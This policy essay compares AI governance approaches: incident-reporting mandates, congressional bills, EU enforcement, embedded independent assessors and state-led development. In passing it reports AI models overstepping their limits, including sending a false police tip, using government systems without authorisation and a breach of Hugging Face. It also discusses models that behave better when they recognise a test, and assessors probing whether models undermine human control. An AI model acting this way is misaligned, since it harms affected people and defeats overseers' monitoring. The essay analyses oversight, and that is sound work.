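The deadlines in both states start only when the developer knows about the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company noticed in late September and reported to the police in early October. Whether or not either law would have covered that event, a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the two months before the company noticed. Legislators who want faster reports must also require companies to monitor their models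 closely.

### The October 2026 mandate

The federal government announced its own reporting duty on 9 October 2026, just after Anthropic told officials that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems during tests. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created five days earlier, responded with a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published in full.

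The Force told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organisations affected, and to help anyone who had suffered harm. It then told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the damage, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards against a repeat. The Force's leaders wrote that this "notification and remediation process is not optional."

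The statement left out most of what makes a reporting rule workable. It did not define an incident or specify how soon "immediately" meant. It warned that the Force would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs, but named no penalty and no body to impose one.

It also cited no law. In the United States, officials generally need authority from Congress, or a contract, to impose such a duty on a private company. President Biden's 2023 order, which told developers to share the results of safety tests, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. The October statement refers instead to a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier developers, apparently the White House Accord of 29 September. But that accord is voluntary, and its four layers of controls and audits include no duty to report incidents to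 the government. On the public evidence, the mandate has no clear legal basis of its own.

The Force's next steps were milder. It held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, by a White House account, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on building a reporting system for the companies. The following day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents in which a model oversteps its controls. Hoefer notes that these practices are voluntary.

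Even so, a company would be unwise to treat the demand as empty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. The people behind it run powerful agencies. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, is the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, another of its leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and might do so if a developer promised to report incidents and then hid one. The government can also withhold contracts or require export licences, as it did for some Anthropic models in June.

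On 3 December, the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance matters once prosecutors are already investigating a company, so it gives developers a reason to keep good controls but doesn't require them to report anything.

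Supporters of binding rules can also criticize this kind of pressure. A statute specifies what a company must report, how large the fine can be and which court will hear its appeal. Under the October demand, an executive has to guess how officials will react, which might depend on how well the company gets on with the White House that month. Written rules limit the inspector as well as the company, which may be a reason for developers to want them.

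### The bills before Congress

Only Congress could give the October demand firm legal force nationwide, and its members have proposed several kinds of law. The Congressional Research Service named two in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain AI systems before use, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions about areas such as jobs and housing. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, then a discussion draft, deals more directly with frontier models and would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing.

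The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that violated the ban would owe at least $1 million, the maximum penalty in California, for each day of violation, so it could not treat the fine as a one-off cost of doing business.

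Anthropic had been privately circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, and three features drew attention:

- Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Critics of such a rule can point out that a developer could pick an evaluator with little skill or little independence, and no public body would have checked either.
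- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that avoided testing could not deploy its model at all, whatever the risk turned out to be.
- The bill would override some state laws. Anthropic answered the critics on this point by conceding that the wording was "not precise enough" and saying that it would rewrite it.

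The second feature probably matters most because it puts the burden of proof on the government, which must make its case while the developer still controls the model. To show that a catastrophe is imminent, officials would need good evidence about the model, but the risk may well be uncertain until someone has tested it. In Europe, the Commission decides first, and the company can then challenge the decision in court.

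A government that can block a model on its own authority can also do it to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has some experience of this power, since the administration made it suspend access to one of its models in 2026. Its approach has merit because a judge would make such abuse harder. But protecting developers doesn't require a threshold as high as proof of imminent catastrophe, since a court could review an official order within days without requiring that proof.

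The override matters because if Congress replaced the state reporting duties with a weaker federal duty, a developer could end up with fewer obligations than it has now. How much of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would remain in force under Anthropic's bill depends on wording that the company promised to rewrite. Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

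### Would companies say less?

Supporters of voluntary agreements worry about candour, and binding rules have to address that worry too. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same details would help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. The voluntary federal practices of October include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-proof logs and analysing the root cause, so a company that follows them carefully will also produce records that its opponents can use in court.

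Recent events give the objection some force. Anthropic reported its models' actions itself, and the Super Intelligence Force publicly rebuked the company, calling the use of government systems "fraudulent". OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the summer break-ins and may now face formal investigations in Europe. A rival with a similar incident in its logs might decide it is safer not to report it.

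A company has less reason to hide an incident if it is likely to be caught. The AI Office has a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. California's law protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks. These measures make it harder for an executive to hide an incident, because any engineer who knows about it might report it.

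A legislature can also keep reports confidential, bar plaintiffs from using them as evidence, and reserve the largest fines for concealment. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Hoefer notes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has recommended that reporting rules cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports. Under a voluntary agreement, an agency can promise not to punish a company for what it reports, but stopping a private citizen from suing over it generally takes a law.

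The European Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers and for failures that its honest answers reveal. Companies' willingness to answer honestly will depend largely on whether the Commission gives credit to those that come forward.

### Can inspectors keep up?

Critics also say that law is too slow for AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and did not gain its powers over general-purpose models until more than five years later. Meanwhile, the EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

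That delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. A law also doesn't have to name particular tests. The AI Act sets broad duties and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice, which experts can revise without reopening the law. But enforcement is also slow. In July OpenAI disclosed its break-in, the Commission's requests became public in October, and a formal investigation may not open until January. The Super Intelligence Force answered Anthropic's disclosure the same day, but it could do so partly because it made no legal findings and imposed no penalty.

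The shortage of expertise is harder to answer. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and technical skill to use them.

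A legal right to a model's source code is of little use to an office where few people can interpret it. A company that resents the inspection could also comply by sending thousands of pages and leaving the staff to find the relevant ones. Voluntary testing has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a cooperative developer will help the staff find what they need. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which would help if it can find people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies that make them.

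## The case for independent assessors

Some proposals go further than lending outside experts to the European Commission and would routinely place independent assessors between governments and developers in overseeing AI.

Supporters of independent assessors argue that each side may believe a third party when it would not believe the other. If a developer says that its new model never left its test environment, officials can doubt it, because the company would lose customers if it admitted otherwise. If officials say that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer may suspect them of pursuing a political quarrel. An assessor who owns no shares in the company and takes no orders from the officials has less reason to distort the result in either side's favor. The state and the company then need to trust each other less, though both must trust the assessor's ability and integrity.

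Developers also hold material that they would show an outsider but not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine that information and share their evidence and conclusions.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, the developer hires an auditor, much as companies hire accountants. The auditor sees only what the contract allows, and the developer usually decides what to publish. The White House Accord's promise of outside audits allows this arrangement. But an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

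Licensed private verifiers would answer to the state as well. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such a scheme in 2019. The government would set the results it wants, license private verifiers to secure them, and require each developer to hire one. Developers would still pay their verifiers, but a lax verifier could lose its licence. Developers might all choose the most lenient verifier, so the government would need enough expertise to notice.

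An embedded assessor sends staff to work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. The assessor writes its own report, and the developer can usually remove confidential details.

The remaining design uses federally funded research and development centers. Outside bodies such as universities run these centers for the US government. Some already do secret work for the defence and intelligence agencies, so they could examine a model alongside classified evidence.

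| Design | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Who publishes | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit paid for by the developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, because the law requires it | Whatever the law or licence requires | The verifier or the regulator, depending on the law | The developer, within legal limits |
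| Embedded assessor | Often the assessor's own donors | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The assessor | The developer, for confidential information |
| Federally funded research center | The government | Models and classified tests | Mostly the government | The government, for classified information |

### Why work inside the company?

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that a company may use a model internally for a long time before selling it, and that the danger depends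 partly on the company's own procedures. A tester with only a login can't see whether the company's monitors cover every copy of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Some evidence suggests that giving assessors the access insiders have helps. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

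In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a METR team. The company has provided six METR employees with equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the six employees can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

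Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It compares METR's team to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

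METR had less freedom under an older kind of agreement. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, without pay, and recorded its observations on 23 September. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, which appeared when the model came out on 9 November. By then, METR (2026) was directing readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

### OpenAI's four assessors

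OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it named on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are asking whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
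- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. It can examine saved copies of the model and the records of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
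- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but finds it falls short of Altman's promise.

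Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its team's access is not comparable to that of an OpenAI employee. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI also approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse few requests.

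Conversations with employees are more restricted. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor over lunch that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI hasn't approved that engineer to speak with assessors, the assessor must involve the company before the discussion becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish the engineer's account unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. These rules protect OpenAI from office rumours, but they make it harder for Apollo to learn what employees would rather not say in front of their managers.

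Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
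|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly that of the company's own risk-assessment team | A separate, narrower scope for each |
| Duration | Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Delay or veto | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay |

A delay in publication can be reasonable, because a company may need time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. But the company could also use the delay to withhold a damaging finding until after the model's launch.

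According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But it can ask Apollo to remove any confidential evidence behind the finding. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's main argument for embedding assessors was that models can be dangerous before their release, so this rule keeps some of the most useful results from the public. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but the government may not see them.

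### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR published a review that shows what an outside assessor can add even with limited access. METR examined whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment "low" as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to a commentary on the new one, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

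METR's reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public version. They had agreed to the work before the October arrangement and did not have the access it provided, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

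Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably can't do much harmful work without anyone noticing. It also argues that the models are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some models were.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

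A developer that watches its current model well may be able to keep the next one safe in the same way, but if the current model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, its safety becomes less reassuring with every improvement.

The internal version also contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone with only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Without the review, officials who lacked the internal version would have had no good way to discover this.

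METR had found fault with Anthropic's evidence before. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November it again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

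METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning three times but accepted its overall conclusion about risk each time. This may be because the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how a developer would respond to a review that found the risk to be high.

### When the evidence stays secret

A review is more convincing if others can check it. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, doubts that "verification" is the right word for much of this work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants assessors to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much evidence as possible. Other researchers could then judge the assessors' work, and a developer would gain less by choosing a friendly assessor.

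On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

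The British Parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about these redactions on 27 November. A week later, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote back that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". By her account, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

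Members of Parliament therefore know more than they would have without METR, but they have to take its word on an important question. Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings, which is reassuring because a company might be expected to dispute an error that made its technology look more worrying. If Anthropic had disagreed, the committee could not have told who was right. An agency with security clearances could read the full evidence on Parliament's behalf, but someone would have to persuade or compel Anthropic to share it.

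### Research centers and Executive Order 14409

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an assessor for the opposite problem, a government whose judgements outsiders can't check. It is concerned that Executive Order 14409 leaves the NSA's director to both set and apply the classified threshold.

The federation wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centers as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, so the extra cost should be manageable. Because their government agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on developers for money and have no stake in whether a particular model is covered.

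The centers would do the technical assessment, and federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar division in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud computing services.

Having a research center check an agency's work would be an improvement for developers, though perhaps a modest one. The center could catch a faulty benchmark that the agency had missed. But these centers have long-standing relationships with the agencies they would check, and the Defense Department, which would choose them, also oversees the NSA. A company that feared political pressure might want an assessor with fewer ties to the government.

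The Federation of American Scientists also wants clearer rules for choosing trusted partners, because the order gives no public criteria. It proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company, for instance, could then see whether it qualified and object if officials chose a less suitable firm with better connections.

### How independent can they be?

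Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too little independence and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated people at the client company would generally have a conflict of interest.

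Funding can create ties too. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. One of the foundation's chief executives at the time was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. A government that relied on METR would want to know about such links, even though the grant is old and METR has published criticism of Anthropic that a captured assessor would be unlikely to make.

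OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a news report that Mowshowitz relays. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Both developers have rules about conflicts of interest. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assessed.

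Stricter independence rules would help, but they would also shrink an already small pool of assessors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect oversight of both companies. Many of the people who can understand a frontier model's training have worked for a developer or have friends who do. Excluding them all could leave independent assessors who miss important flaws. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Governments could enlarge the pool by paying to train assessors, though that would take years.

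### Who can stop a release?

An assessor that finds a serious danger can publish a warning or complain to the developer's board, but the developer still decides whether to release the model and can end the arrangement if it is voluntary. METR used to stress that it had not audited any company and did not provide meaningful oversight.

A board can use an assessor's findings only if it requests or receives them. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to consider the public interest, had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

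Governments could give assessors more power. In 2024 a group of leading Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice and called on states to require independent audits before a model's release. Auditors would have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. For the most dangerous models, states could also require developers to get independent experts to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before further training or release. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* contains the group's full recommendations.

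Under such a law, assessors would no longer depend on the developer's permission. Their mistakes would also become more serious, because a wrong judgement could delay a safe model for months or allow a dangerous one to be released. Someone would also have to choose the assessors, and if officials did so without public criteria, developers would have the same reason to distrust the assessors as they now have to distrust the officials.

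## The cases for state-led development and for separation

Voluntary agreements, binding rules and independent assessors all leave private companies in charge of building frontier models. Some critics want governments to lead this work because they think the technology is too dangerous or too strategically important to leave to companies. Others fear that governments and large technology companies are already too close, and that more cooperation would put both beyond the public's control.

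### An allied public-private partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out one plan for state leadership in some detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Under this plan, the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would build frontier models together. The allies could include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies could include Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

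Cost is a large part of the argument. Belfield estimated that if trends continued, training a frontier model would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster used to train it would cost about ten times as much. Universities and start-ups could not afford this, so only the largest technology companies, a single government or a group of governments could build such models.

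People often call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme that allies help to pay for and private contractors build. Rival states can work together at CERN because its physics has little military use. Frontier models, however, have military uses and spies could steal them, so Belfield would leave China out. He concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

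He ranks the three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best:

| | Private companies | One government | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race with rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria. A single government ranks below private companies on three, because other states might fear an attack and because its leaders could use the models to undermine democracy at home. These ranks are Belfield's own judgements. The allied project also ranks last on feasibility, and its other advantages don't matter if it isn't feasible.

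Allies would have less say than the word "partnership" suggests. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, but the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Allies would still have some bargaining power, since the United States depends on Taiwanese, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies for advanced chips.

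### Security and chips

The plan's security measures would greatly change daily life at an AI company. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, he wrote, no developer had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. The top two levels are for defence against hostile states. The partnership's clusters would be in the United States, and the country's national security agencies would guard them. Staff might have to disclose their finances and drug habits, ask permission to attend a conference abroad, leave their phones outside and work in cramped rooms without windows.

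Belfield doubts that any company would do this alone. The rules would slow its research and drive away recruits while its rivals carried on as before. American employers also generally can't turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it.

The partnership would start with a pilot to train one frontier model. Companies would already have bought the current generation of chips, so the members would order the next generation in advance. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. The partnership would absorb private developers' frontier projects only later. Chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, perhaps exclusively, and a developer that stayed out would be limited to smaller models.

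On that timetable, private companies would probably release several more generations of frontier models before the partnership took over. Belfield proposes three other institutions, which could oversee some of that work:

- National regulators would require developers to give notice before training a frontier model. In time, a developer might need approval both to train the model and to release it.
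- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards, monitor whether companies and countries follow them, and spread the benefits of the technology.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. Each chip would have an identity number, and some might not start a large training run until several parties had approved it cryptographically.

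Access to chips is the main incentive for both companies and countries, since any that refused oversight could not get enough chips to train a frontier model. Companies that joined the partnership would also profit from its models. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the developers at market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke lawsuits and political resistance.

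All of this assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge numbers of scarce chips. If developers learned to train them with far less computing power, or to spread the training across many ordinary data centres, governments would lose much of their control over AI development. Belfield accepts that his proposals would then make much less sense.

The argument from cost looks weaker than it did in 2024. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion that year, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Companies have so far found the money without a state partner, so the case for an allied project rests more on security and legitimacy.

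### National projects and public shares

Others have proposed that the US government lead AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the government put all such work into a single project under its direct control. The government might not have to take over any company, because buying up the necessary computing power would prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. The paper also warns that a careless or poorly guarded project "may do more damage to national security than the status quo".

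According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a national project would probably also need to prevent unauthorised AI development outside it to succeed, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. China would probably see that as a threat. Belfield hopes that an allied project would frighten China less, since an American president would find it hard to secretly plan a surprise attack with so many partners watching.

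Brandon Jackson makes a more modest proposal in the essays by Krasodomski and colleagues. He wants a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC, publicly owned and protected by charter from political control. It would build useful applications and earn its income from their use. The state would have its own engineers, and citizens would have an alternative to the large companies. But private developers would still be free to build dangerous models.

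Some American politicians would rather have the public own part of the existing companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in each of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax on their stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An independent seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would probably influence safety mainly through its choice of directors.

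That month President Trump also spoke of the government taking stakes in AI companies, and in July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving it a 5% stake. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) that this looked more like "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies" than a dividend for the public.

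A stake would also give the government a conflict of interest. Abdullahi (2026) raises this problem too, in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. If safety testers delayed a model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the government would lose more than $4 billion. Sanders's bill could start with payments of more than $1,000 to every American, which would give voters their own reason to want the models released quickly.

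In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both full and partial government ownership of AI. He argues that competing companies try many ideas and discover which ones work, while officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also fears for free speech. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His point about competition is a good argument against putting all AI development in one organization, but it has less force against a public project that competes with private ones.

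### Trusting the state with the models

Supporters of state leadership assume that citizens can trust a government with frontier AI more than they can trust companies under pressure from investors and rivals. Belfield's version requires less trust in any one government, because allies and companies would have to be consulted and he wants Congress and the courts to supervise the project. He admits that his plan would still concentrate power further by reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. Secrecy could also shield officials' mistakes from criticism, as it did when the United States wrongly feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

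The case for state-led development would be much weaker if a government AI project suffered a leak or was used against domestic opponents. It would also be much weaker if private developers became secure enough to withstand hostile states while outside testers kept finding and fixing flaws in their models. However, if a foreign intelligence service stole a leading company's model, many people who now prefer private development would probably change their minds.

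Supporters of cooperation can reply that a government doesn't have to build the models to protect them. It could require every developer to improve security at once and help them do it, which would remove the competitive disadvantage that Belfield describes. Separating the builder from the tester also preserves a useful check. An agency that finds a serious flaw in a private company's model has little to lose by reporting it, but officials who have spent $50 billion of public money on a model would have strong reasons to call it safe.

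### Companies as political powers

People who want to keep states and technology companies apart often begin with how powerful the companies already are. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the developer Inflection AI, wrote that "AI's creators are themselves geopolitical actors". They called the emerging order "technopolar" because technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. Outside China, a handful of companies decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where.

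Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (GZERO Media, May 2025) gives an example from the war in Ukraine. In 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites. When Ukraine later asked for coverage near Crimea so it could attack Russian ships with sea drones, Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that governments should involve AI companies more closely in governing the technology. They wanted developers to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, while states kept the final veto and guarded against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The essay's readers could see that Suleyman's company stood to gain a role in these negotiations, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it, since an agreement that developers ignored would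 achieve little.

Bronwen Maddox of Chatham House replied in 2024 that this picture leaves out how much power states still have over technology companies. "State power and tech power interact, and have long done so", she wrote in her foreword to the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues. She noted that India frequently shuts down internet access and increasingly shapes what social networks censor. American export controls affect where companies build factories and how they develop chips.

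Events in 2026 support Maddox. The US government made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and the Pentagon's separate dispute with the company showed other companies how the government might respond if they defied it. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution warned that officials could "partially nationalize your company" or "burn it to the ground" (GZERO Media, 2026).

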